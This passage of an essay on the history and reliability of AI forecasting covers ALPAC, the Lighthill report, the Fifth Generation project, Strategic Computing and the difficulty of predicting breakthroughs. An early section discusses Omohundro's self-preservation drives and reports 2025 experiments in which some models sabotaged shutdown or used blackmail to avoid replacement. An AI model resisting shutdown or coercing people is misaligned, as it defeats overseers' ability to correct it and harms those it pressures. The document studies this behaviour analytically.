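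Armstrong and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that an AI could develop such drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain because every step makes the chess computer better at chess, so nothing in its original programming would prevent the behaviour. The strong claim requires more assumptions.

Human behavior is one difficulty for Omohundro's argument. If almost any intelligent agent develops these drives, people should have them too, but many people turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. Omohundro could reply that AIs will have different motives from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find both replies plausible, but see no real evidence for them in his paper.

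Omohundro also expected an AI to reorganise its goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and then to choose whatever has the highest expected value. An agent that doesn't behave as if it had such a rule can be exploited. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus the payments. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent too, and they don't usually lose money this way repeatedly. An AI might also decide that the change was too risky, because it could permanently lose any value it left out of the rule. The pressure to be consistent would be strongest where competitors were likely to exploit any weakness.

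The drives must also be strong enough to cause harm. An AI that sought more computing power but stopped when this would hurt someone would not be very dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues think ruthless behaviour is more likely if AIs have simple goals, like the chess computer's, because a simple goal leaves out most of what people care about. They compare Omohundro's model, which describes an idealised agent, to the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers can use the model by explaining how their own systems would differ from it.

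Experiments on language models have since supported the weak claim. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and kept working, while others nearly always allowed it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models from several developers, set in fictional companies. In some tests the model learned that the company was about to replace it, and in some it had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every developer took harmful actions, including blackmail, in at least some of the tests.

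It is less clear that they did so for Omohundro's reason. In Palisade's experiment, a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems, which fits his argument well. But some of the models in Anthropic's tests resisted replacement even when the new model would have pursued the same goal, so protecting the goal gave them no reason to resist. They may have learned the behaviour from human writing, which contains many people and fictional robots trying to stay alive. Omohundro did not expect it to arise that way.

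The 2025 experiments don't settle the strong claim. The results varied more between models, and with the wording of the instructions, than one would expect if nearly every AI had strong drives. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals. However, none of these models was superintelligent, and Omohundro's reasoning should apply better to systems that can plan further ahead. Both sets of experiments mainly tested self-protection, so they provide little evidence on whether AIs would try to acquire resources.

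## Government programmes that relied on AI forecasts

Forecasts of useful machines have influenced far more public spending than philosophical arguments about machines have. From the 1950s to the 1990s, governments started research programmes because experts expected quick results, and cut them when other experts expected none.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had chosen sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might be translating several languages in important fields within three to five years. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded about a decade of research.

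In October 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait for his bets about AI to pay off. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first considered whether anyone needed machine translation. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field with 200 hours of study or less.

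Machine translation also performed poorly. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force had people correct its machine's output, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators, and an average document took 109 days.

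The 1954 translations were more readable than those of ten years later because the later programs were given text that nobody had selected for them. The 1954 program had produced sentences like "They prepare ammonite." In an article on space biology, one later system translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", and another printed both "onion" and "bow" because it could not determine which was correct. Pierce warned that small experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive".

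The committee forecast that machine translation of general scientific text, without human help, was not "in immediate prospect". It relied partly on Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but it needed basic knowledge that nobody had. He thought it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would get that knowledge.

ALPAC is now famous for ending the field of machine translation, but its members wanted work on language to continue "in the name of science". Its chairman, Pierce, proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation and related subjects, which was about $2 million a year by the committee's count.

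Hutchins (1996) writes that the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. The decline was less sudden than this suggests. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had closed before the report, Nelson (1967) still found a few American projects the year after it, and one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the research cost $12 to $13 million, not the $20 million usually quoted, which includes computer equipment, some loosely related linguistics and $59,000 for ALPAC itself.

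ALPAC's forecast of translation quality was accurate, since good machine translation of general text took another half century. Its forecast of demand was less accurate because the committee considered only Americans who needed to read Russian. Research continued in Europe and Japan, where people had other needs, and some readers welcomed a rough translation when they would otherwise have had none. One of the four systems whose output ALPAC reprinted was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976.

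The agencies could have learned most of this sooner. By 1960 Bar-Hillel had explained why ambiguous words would make the translation programs fail, and in 1962, after eight years of work on the Georgetown project, people still had to correct its output.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field as an outsider. He spent two months on it and called the result a "highly personal view". In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) doubts that the survey was truly independent, citing Agar's finding in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had strongly steered Lighthill.

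The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contained a survey and four replies. In 1972, respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill rejected these bold forecasts.

Lighthill approved of AI research that aimed at a specific kind of automation or at understanding the brain. He criticised the work in between, on general problem solving, language and hand-eye coordination, which he labelled "Building Robots". He thought it had failed mainly because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger.

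If a program has 10 options at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Lighthill concluded that faster computers would not make general methods work, and that programs worked only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem. He thought the intelligence in chess programs came from people, who told the program how to judge a position, while the computer added speed.

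In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces it. In the example above, a rule of thumb that cut 10 options to 3 at each step would leave about 530,000 twelve-step plans instead of a trillion. He also objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main aim, studying how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of who or what solves them. Lighthill had praised conventional automatic landing systems for aircraft, but McCarthy pointed out that these relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would take AI.

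McCarthy did concede that some researchers had invented general schemes for intelligence that were wrong, and had published predictions with specific dates based on them. He mentioned that he would lose £250 if chess programs did not improve enough by 1978. He lost the bet that year when the chess master David Levy, who had taken the other side, beat the best program.

Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work, complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but never asked for their views, although American research was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight rather than for their own sake. The other British replies were divided. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended Lighthill's middle category as basic research that the other two would need. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist,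 largely agreed with Lighthill, as did Michie's Edinburgh colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about the mind.

Several of Lighthill's judgements were specific enough to check.

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| General systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before 2000 | Right |
| The methods of SHRDLU, the block-moving program, would not extend to much wider subjects | Right |
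| The 1970s were too early for teaching programs that converse with pupils | Right |
| Machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" | Wrong by the 1990s, when machines read handwritten cheques and addresses |
| Large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" | Too harsh; dictation programs for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 |

Lighthill was a much better forecaster than the scientists who wrote to him, but his forecast did not settle what Britain should fund. He looked 25 years ahead and considered anything after 2000 too uncertain to influence a decision. Under that rule, a council would reject any research that needed thirty years to produce results, however valuable those results might be.

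Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, as Bushell recounts, and the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. One of Longuet-Higgins's doctoral students, Geoffrey Hinton, had trouble finding money in Britain and moved to the United States, where he became a leading researcher on neural networks. His career alone can't show how much damage the cuts did, but it suggests looking at the researchers who left. The council knew of Sutherland's and Michie's objections, since it had printed them in the same volume as the survey.

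### When the first AI winter began

Muehlhauser compared histories of the first AI winter and found that they disagree about when it began. Some start it around 1973, with Lighthill's report and a fall in funding from DARPA. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973. It began with the ALPAC report and included a 1969 book in which Minsky and Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. Nils Nilsson accepts that basic research was hurt by Lighthill's report and by the Mansfield Amendment, which tied DARPA's money to military missions. But he thinks the promise of applications kept total funding up.

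These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different budgets. Machine translation lost its American funding in 1966 and basic research lost its British funding in 1973, while American work on expert systems was about to grow. Anyone who cites AI winters as evidence that optimism always fails therefore needs to specify whose funding was cut.

### The expert-systems boom

An expert system has two main parts, a store of knowledge taken from human specialists and a program that draws conclusions from it. Users of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, entered a patient's age, where a blood sample came from and whether the bacteria were rod-shaped. MYCIN then recommended antibiotics and calculated doses from body weight. Trappl (1986) guessed in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* that people had already built more than 1,000 expert systems. By the late 1980s the chemical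 company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

Muehlhauser admits that the evidence about this boom is mixed, but he thinks the optimism was about narrow products. The database of published dates contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, all based on hardware trends. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing intelligent computers to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Two years later, *Fortune* reported Minsky and Roger Schank's view that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

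His reading fits the companies better than the governments. A company could be satisfied with an expert system that checked orders, but the official programmes of the 1980s also promised machines that could see, understand speech and translate, which no collection of expert rules could do.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the response to it

Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. The planners expected the next important kind of computer to work by logical inference, with many processors running at once. They wanted machines that could make 100 million to a billion inferences a second, hold a conversation, interpret pictures and translate with 90% accuracy. Trappl gives a budget of $45 million for the first three years. The whole project cost around $400 million.

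The project's engineers built fast parallel machines that reached the lower end of the speed target, but they did not achieve conversation, vision or translation in the form the planners had described. Ordinary workstations became so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for logic, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free. As with Moravec's and Waltz's forecasts, the hardware was easier to predict. The planners had some warning of this, because builders of expert systems were already complaining that the slow part was getting knowledge out of experts, which faster inference did not speed up.

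Other governments acted on Japan's forecast before anyone could test it. Trappl lists about $300 million for Britain's Alvey programme and $1.5 billion for the European Community's ESPRIT. A group of American companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), with $15 million a year for a ten-year project on AI and new computer designs. The US Defense Department asked for $600 million. The programmes also covered chips and ordinary software, so not all of this money was for AI.

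The Alvey programme restored funding that Britain had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. An official evaluation later found that it had brought universities and companies together but had not made the British computer industry more competitive. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as rules. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, estimated in 1986 that this would take 350 person-years, but Cyc's staff were still adding rules decades later.

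### Strategic Computing

DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent roughly $1 billion on the programme over the next ten years. The agency chose three military applications, one each for the army, air force and navy, and scheduled their demonstrations. It expected the applications' requirements to drive progress in the underlying technology.

| Application | What DARPA planned | What it got |
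|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986, cross open country in 1987, then longer mixed routes by about 1990 | Followed about 1 km of road at walking pace in 1985; crossed about 600 m of rough ground at 3 km/h in 1987; DARPA then wound the project down |
| Pilot's aid | Software that advises a fighter pilot in combat, mature by the early 1990s | Demonstrations in simulators; a later army version flew in a helicopter in the late 1990s |
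| Battle management | Software that predicts events and suggests actions to naval commanders, by the early 1990s | Useful planning aids at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters from the mid-1980s, but much narrower than the plan |

The vehicle's first test was more or less on time, which must have made the rest of the schedule look reasonable. But following a road in good light did not show that the vehicle could manage the later steps, much as translating sentences in 1954 had not shown that machines could translate journals. Shadows and changes in the light could cause the vehicle to make errors. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 230 km of desert, and none got further than 12 km. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, achieving something like the 1990 goal about fifteen years late.

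The battle-management work did better because its builders limited it to smaller problems, such as tracking which ships were ready for duty. DARPA also supported a planning program that helped the military move equipment for the Gulf War in 1991. Officials, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that this program had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI.

Drew McDermott, who chaired the 1984 panel on the "AI winter", said that colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years were deeply uneasy about inflated expectations. He described a worst case in which, five years later, the autonomous vehicles had failed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, the start-ups had collapsed and researchers had renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

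Much of what McDermott warned about happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 about slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry. McDermott gave no probability, so nobody can score him as a forecaster. But officials in 1984 had good reason to listen to him, because he was arguing against his own interests when he warned that his field was getting too much credit.

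### Acting too early and waiting too long

Paying for research that fails can still be a reasonable decision. Acting on a forecast is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C, where p is the chance that the forecast is right, B is the benefit of having acted on it and C is the cost of acting. For machine translation, C was about $20 million by ALPAC's count. If it had worked, the most the government could have saved was its whole translation bill of $13 million a year, or $130 million over ten years. The break-even probability is therefore 20 ÷ 130, or about 15%. In 1954, someone who gave Dostert's forecast a one-in-six chance could have defended the spending. By 1966 nobody had good reason to expect success within the next decade with that probability, and ALPAC was right to stop paying for quick results.

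The losses from delaying research are harder to measure. An auditor can add up what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, but nobody can count the discoveries that British researchers would have made between 1973 and 1982. Excessive optimism therefore looks like the more damaging error, whether or not it is. One error can also lead to the other. Inflated promises helped provoke the cuts of 1966 and 1973, and fear of falling behind Japan later helped restore funding, along with promises that were again too large.

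Pierce's proposal was a sensible way to limit both risks. He would have kept funding basic research at a modest, steady level and made funding for practical systems depend on evidence that they worked.

Governments now face a similar problem with the dangers of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with help from experts nominated by 30 countries, calls it an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may be unprepared if AI improves suddenly. The report treats slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible, and does not settle on a date for any level of AI. It describes policies that take effect when tests find a dangerous ability, or that require developers to show that a model is safe before release.

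Such policies depend less on getting the date right than DARPA's schedule or Lighthill's 25-year limit did. They still require some forecasting, because a government has to judge whether it would have time to respond between the first warning and the harm.

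## Why disruptive innovation makes distant AI forecasts unreliable

DARPA's schedule for a driverless vehicle assumed that the methods of 1983 would keep improving until they were good enough. Claude Shannon had described the weakness of such plans in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought predictions about technology went wrong in two ways. People extend the past in a straight line, although technology tends to grow exponentially, so they usually predict too little. They also fail to foresee "great and sudden mutations", so they predict faster trains and dismiss aeroplanes as too fanciful.

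Forecasters can avoid the mistake of assuming linear growth by plotting their data on a logarithmic scale, as Moravec and Kurzweil did with computing power. But they can't use data about an existing technology to predict when a disruptive one will arrive. For example, nobody could have used data about trains to predict when the aeroplane would be invented.

### Two meanings of disruption

Writers often call such surprises "disruptive innovation", a term with a strict meaning and a loose one.

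The strict meaning of "disruptive innovation" comes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who studied makers of computer disk drives. Established companies usually led in introducing drives that stored more data, which their existing customers wanted. But newcomers led when a new kind of drive was smaller, lighter and more rugged but stored no more data, and the established companies often failed. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes a disruptive innovation as one that starts out worse than existing products on the accepted measures but appeals to customers at the edge of the market, perhaps because it is cheaper or more convenient. It then improves until it takes over the mainstream. Christensen and his colleagues complain that popular writers use the term for any new technology or start-up that threatens an industry.

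The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), which American defence agencies commissioned, uses "disruptive" in the looser sense. It defines a disruptive technology as an innovative technology that has sudden and unexpected effects, whether or not it was ever worse than its rivals.

An invented example shows how disruption in Christensen's sense can make a forecast wrong. An established method scores 60 out of 100 on some test and gains 2 points a year. A rival scores 20 and gains 8 points a year. Someone who charts only the best score each year sees a steady line and expects a perfect score in 20 years. But the rival, which does not appear on the chart until it takes the lead, overtakes the established method in less than seven years and reaches 100 after ten.

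A forecast can also be too early if the leading method stalls and no alternative is ready. This happened to people who expected hand-written rules to produce good machine translation.

In the looser sense, disruption may not show up in the data until it happens. The National Research Council warns that forecasters who rely only on historical data will overestimate the importance of gradual innovation. It adds that a technology may exist for many years before it has its effect. Engineers developed the basics of the internet in the 1960s, but it took almost three decades to open to commercial use, and the web browser made it disruptive. A forecaster in 1975 could have known all about computer networks and still failed to predict their effects.

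### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala explain the difficulty of forecasting AI by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is progress that people can achieve with hard work and money because they already know roughly what to do. Insight is progress that needs a new and unexpected idea. Armstrong and colleagues later added that the difference is one of degree.

Managers can predict grind fairly well, at least for projects they aren't working on themselves. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of video games, which take design, art, programming and testing. Their release dates often slip, but seldom by a ridiculous amount. Moore's law is their extreme example of predictable grind, because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out.

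Insight is much harder to predict than grind, the progress that comes from steady work. "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) gives the example of estimating when mathematicians will solve the Riemann hypothesis. The problem had been open for so long that a proof was probably not close, but any predicted date would have needed much larger error bars than a date for grind. Human-level AI may be even harder to predict, because nobody knows which ideas it requires, whereas mathematicians at least know what they have to prove.

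Forecasts based on computing power usually assume that intelligence will follow once computers are fast enough. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if the forecaster has shown that no new idea is necessary, and they found that forecasters often had not shown this. They make an exception for Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to scan and simulate a brain. If a detailed enough copy would work without anyone understanding it, most of the remaining work is to improve scanners and computers.

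### How long it takes to have four ideas

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose human-level AI requires k ideas that nobody has had yet, and that such ideas arrive independently at a constant rate, one every m years on average. The wait for each idea then has a mean of m years and a standard deviation that is also m years. To get the total wait, one adds the k means and the k variances (the squares of the standard deviations), which gives:

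mean = km, standard deviation = √(k × m²) = m√k

With four ideas and an average of ten years per idea, the average wait is 40 years, with a standard deviation of 20 years. There is a one-in-ten chance that it will be under 17 years and a one-in-ten chance that it will be over 67. A project made of four engineering jobs, each taking ten years on average with a standard deviation of two, also takes 40 years on average, but its standard deviation is only 4 years.

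In practice nobody knows k. Suppose it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7, which still averages 4. The uncertainty about k adds its own variance:

standard deviation = m × √(mean of k + variance of k) = 10 × √(4 + 4) ≈ 28 years

The middle 80% of outcomes now runs from about 7 to 79 years, so a forecast of "40 years" is of very little use to a planner, even though 40 is the correct average.

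Waiting also improves the forecast less than one might expect. If ten years pass without any of the four ideas, the average remaining wait is still 40 years. If forecasters don't know which ideas matter, they also can't be sure whether the latest idea is one of them.

There may also be more than one way to succeed. If any one of four ideas would be enough, and each takes ten years on average to appear, the average wait for the first is only two and a half years. Armstrong and Sotala say a forecaster would need good grounds to assume this.

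The illustration leaves out a lot, including that ideas build on one another and probably come faster when more people are looking for them. But it shows why an honest forecast range for something that needs insight has to be so wide.

### Neural networks from 1958 to 2012

Neural networks are the most important example in AI, and forecasters both overestimated and underestimated them. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine based on an early network, the perceptron, to walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. Five years later, Shannon described simulated networks with a few thousand nerve cells at most.

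In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have severe limits. Such a network cannot even learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a second layer removes this limit, but at the time nobody had a good way to train a network with two layers. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing".

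Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, made it practical to train neural networks with several layers. By the 1990s these networks were reading handwritten cheques, but on many other problems rival methods worked as well or better and were easier to use. In image recognition, researchers mostly hand-designed the features a program should look for and used learning only for the last step.

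Programs in the ImageNet competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The best program was wrong about 28% of the time in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, cut the error rate to about 16%, while the next best team's was 26%. Within a few years, neural networks were also the dominant method in speech recognition and translation.

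AlexNet combined a training method from the 1980s with graphics chips made for video games and more than a million labelled photographs. It fits two patterns the National Research Council had noticed in earlier disruptive technologies, which often appear when separate fields come together or when an existing technology crosses a threshold in price or performance. AlexNet also shows how hard it is to separate grind from insight, because its main idea was old but needed years of progress in chips before anyone could see how good it was.

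Neural networks only partly fit Christensen's definition. They started out worse on the accepted measures and survived in small niches. But they won by beating the established methods at the task everyone already cared about, and large technology companies adopted them quickly instead of ignoring them.

The well-known dated forecasts from 2005 to 2012 were about human-level AI or the Turing test, and did not cover when neural networks would overtake other methods. Advice from the National Research Council suggests what informed people assumed. The Council advised anyone building a forecasting system to leave pattern recognition and the interpretation of language to people, who were best at them. It also listed neural networks among the promising new tools for forecasters, along with chaos theory and alternate reality games. This was a fair description of 2010, and the Council was not trying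 to forecast AI. But it expected the system to take a number of years to build, and by 2015 programs were making fewer mistakes on ImageNet photographs than a trained human tester.

AI experts were less dismissive. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed them on which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. About 40% chose neural networks and 48% chose cognitive science. So neural networks were one respectable option among many at about the time AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

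A few researchers, including Hinton and Yann LeCun, had worked on neural networks for decades because they expected the approach to succeed. Someone who had listened to them in 2005 would have made a better forecast than someone who followed the majority. But equally determined minorities backed Cyc's hand-written common sense and Blue Brain's simulated tissue, and an outsider had no reliable way to tell which group was right.

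### Go, from a hundred years to nineteen

Forecasts about the board game Go failed in the opposite direction from Simon's forecast about chess. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. He had good reasons. A Go player has around 250 possible moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's method of examining huge numbers of positions would not work. It is also much harder in Go than in chess to write a rule for judging who is ahead.

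In 2014, just after Rémi Coulom's Go program beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start, *Wired* asked him when a program would win without one. He thought it would take perhaps ten more years, though he said he did not like making predictions.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. The win came 19 years after Hut estimated it would take a hundred, and two years after Coulom estimated it would take ten. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but it used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, tasks for which nobody had been able to write rules.

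Hut was probably right about the method he had in mind, since nobody has beaten top professionals with a Go program that works like Deep Blue. Coulom's forecast is more troubling for anyone who relies on experts. He had introduced the search method that AlphaGo used, and AlexNet was already two years old when he gave his estimate. He may not have expected a company with Google's money to take up a problem that small teams had been working on.

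*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* describes a research project that would have tested whether Go programs really jumped ahead of their earlier trend after accounting for better hardware, and calls this a particularly important case to check. Accounting for hardware matters because AlphaGo ran on far more of it than its predecessors did, so some of its strength came from greater spending on hardware.

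### Moravec's paradox

Forecasters also misjudged which tasks would need new ideas, because they ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox is that machines need little computation for the kind of reasoning people find difficult, but an enormous amount for seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that animals' senses and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people pick up a cup without noticing any effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

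The RAND panel of 1964 expected household robots to arrive no later than machines that could pass IQ tests, but machines that can read such tests came first. In 1960, Simon more accurately predicted that people would keep their advantage over machines in rough surroundings.

Since 2012, Moravec's paradox has become a less reliable guide to which tasks machines will find hard. Recognising a face and holding a conversation are easy for people and were extremely hard for programs with hand-written rules. Neural networks learned to do both, while housework remained too hard for machines, probably because people had already put billions of photographs and pages of text online but nobody had made a comparable record of the hand movements used to wash dishes. How hard a task is for a machine therefore depends on the method and the available data, which forecasters cannot know decades ahead.

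### How often technologies jump

If sudden breakthroughs were common, long-range forecasts would be of little use. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) assesses how common such breakthroughs are, using historical data on 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the length of bridges and the power of explosives.

Each jump was measured by how many years early it came. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump came 95 years early.

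| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. In a summary of the results, Grace (2020) counted five more events that caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports another 48 cases in which the earlier trend was so uncertain that the jump might not mean much.

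Shannon's example holds up well. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, equaled more than a century of earlier progress in passenger speed. The first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled about 2,000 years of progress in sending messages.

These figures exaggerate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts suggests treating them as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50 (8%) would have a large and clear jump, compared with 12 of 38 (32%) in the AI Impacts study. The one-third is a guess, so the 8% is only a rough estimate.

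Even in the trends AI Impacts chose, a clear jump equal to a century of progress happened only about once per thousand years of data. At that rate, the chance of such a jump in any single trend during a 30-year forecast is about 3%. The average includes long stretches of slow premodern history, so the modern rate may be higher. Still, jumps this large seem too rare to explain why so many AI forecasts failed.

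### Smooth trends and changing methods

There is a good argument that changes of method matter less than AlexNet and AlphaGo suggest. Many new methods may each add a small step, so overall progress stays smooth even though nobody can predict the next method. Moore's law survived several changes of technology in this way. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by how much information a link could carry over what distance, even though engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre in that time.

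AI has smooth trends too. The rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Even AlexNet did not count as a jump of that size. The best error rate on ImageNet had fallen by about 2.4 percentage points in the year before, and AlexNet cut it by about 9.4, which is roughly four years of progress in one. It was therefore about three years early. (With only two earlier competitions to go by, this is a very rough trend.)

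This argument supports forecasts of things that people have long measured. Forecasts from the 1960s about computers and communication were right much more often than those in other fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) attributes their success to sustained trends.

Smooth trends are less useful for predicting human-level AI. ImageNet did not exist in 2005, so a forecaster that year had no results on it to extrapolate. A forecaster also needs to know what score would indicate human-level AI, which is easy to misjudge. Chess programs improved steadily until they were far better than any person, but their ratings were almost no help in predicting when a machine would hold a conversation.

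AlexNet advanced image recognition by only three years' worth of progress, but it changed what most AI researchers worked on. Forecasters should therefore trust a trend for the quantity it measures but be much more cautious about predicting its consequences.

### When expert judgement is reliable

Experts could still forecast distant AI well if experience taught them roughly how long new ideas take to develop. Armstrong and Sotala doubted this because of research on experts in other professions. The psychologist James Shanteau concluded in 1992 that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Livestock judges and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers and parole officers do badly. The table applies Shanteau's conditions for good judgement to forecasts of human-level AI.

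| Experts tend to do well when | Is this true of dates for human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | No; methods and goals keep changing |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Unclear |
| They agree on what they are looking at | No; they define human-level AI differently |
| The problem is fairly predictable | No, if it needs new ideas |
| People expect some errors | Yes |
| The task repeats | No; it happens once |
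| They get feedback | No, or only decades later |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only for parts, such as hardware |
| They can divide the problem | Partly |
| They have tools to help them decide | Rarely |

Armstrong and Sotala considered tolerance of errors the only condition that AI forecasters clearly meet, and lack of feedback the most serious problem. Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on experts' errors and Gary Klein for his admiration of their intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only in regular environments where they can practise and quickly find out whether they were right.

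Building programs gives AI researchers practice with quick feedback. Simon could find out within days whether a program worked, but he had to wait ten years to check his chess forecast. Becoming a skilled programmer gave him little training in predicting dates.

Armstrong and Sotala thought their database confirmed that experts' dates for AI were no better than non-experts', but Grace found that they had used the wrong column to identify experts, so the database no longer supports that claim. The remaining reasons to doubt expert dates are research into other professions and how widely the dates disagree. These reasons justify caution, but they don't show that an AI researcher's date is no better than anyone else's.

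### What analysts recommend, and whether it works

Armstrong and Sotala advise forecasters to make their task more like those that experts do well, starting by breaking the question into parts. Shanteau compared different professions, however, so his work does not prove that one person becomes more accurate by dividing up a hard problem. In AI forecasting, decomposition has a mixed record. Waltz estimated processors, memory and software separately in 1988, so readers can see that he was too optimistic about hardware and sensibly cautious about software. But a list of parts cannot include an idea that nobody has had, and the Dartmouth research plan failed even though Armstrong and colleagues describe it as well decomposed.

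They also recommend writing down an explicit model instead of relying on intuition. Of their recommendations, this one has the best evidence, though the evidence comes from fields other than AI. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. But researchers can fit a diagnostic formula to data from thousands of earlier patients, and they have no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to fit a forecasting model to.

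Armstrong and colleagues conclude from five case studies that models beat intuition in AI as well. Their clearest support came from Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, but his predictions for 2019 later did much worse. The more certain benefit of a model is that other people can check its parts, such as Moravec's estimate of the retina, and find mistakes, which they can't do with a feeling that AI is twenty years away.

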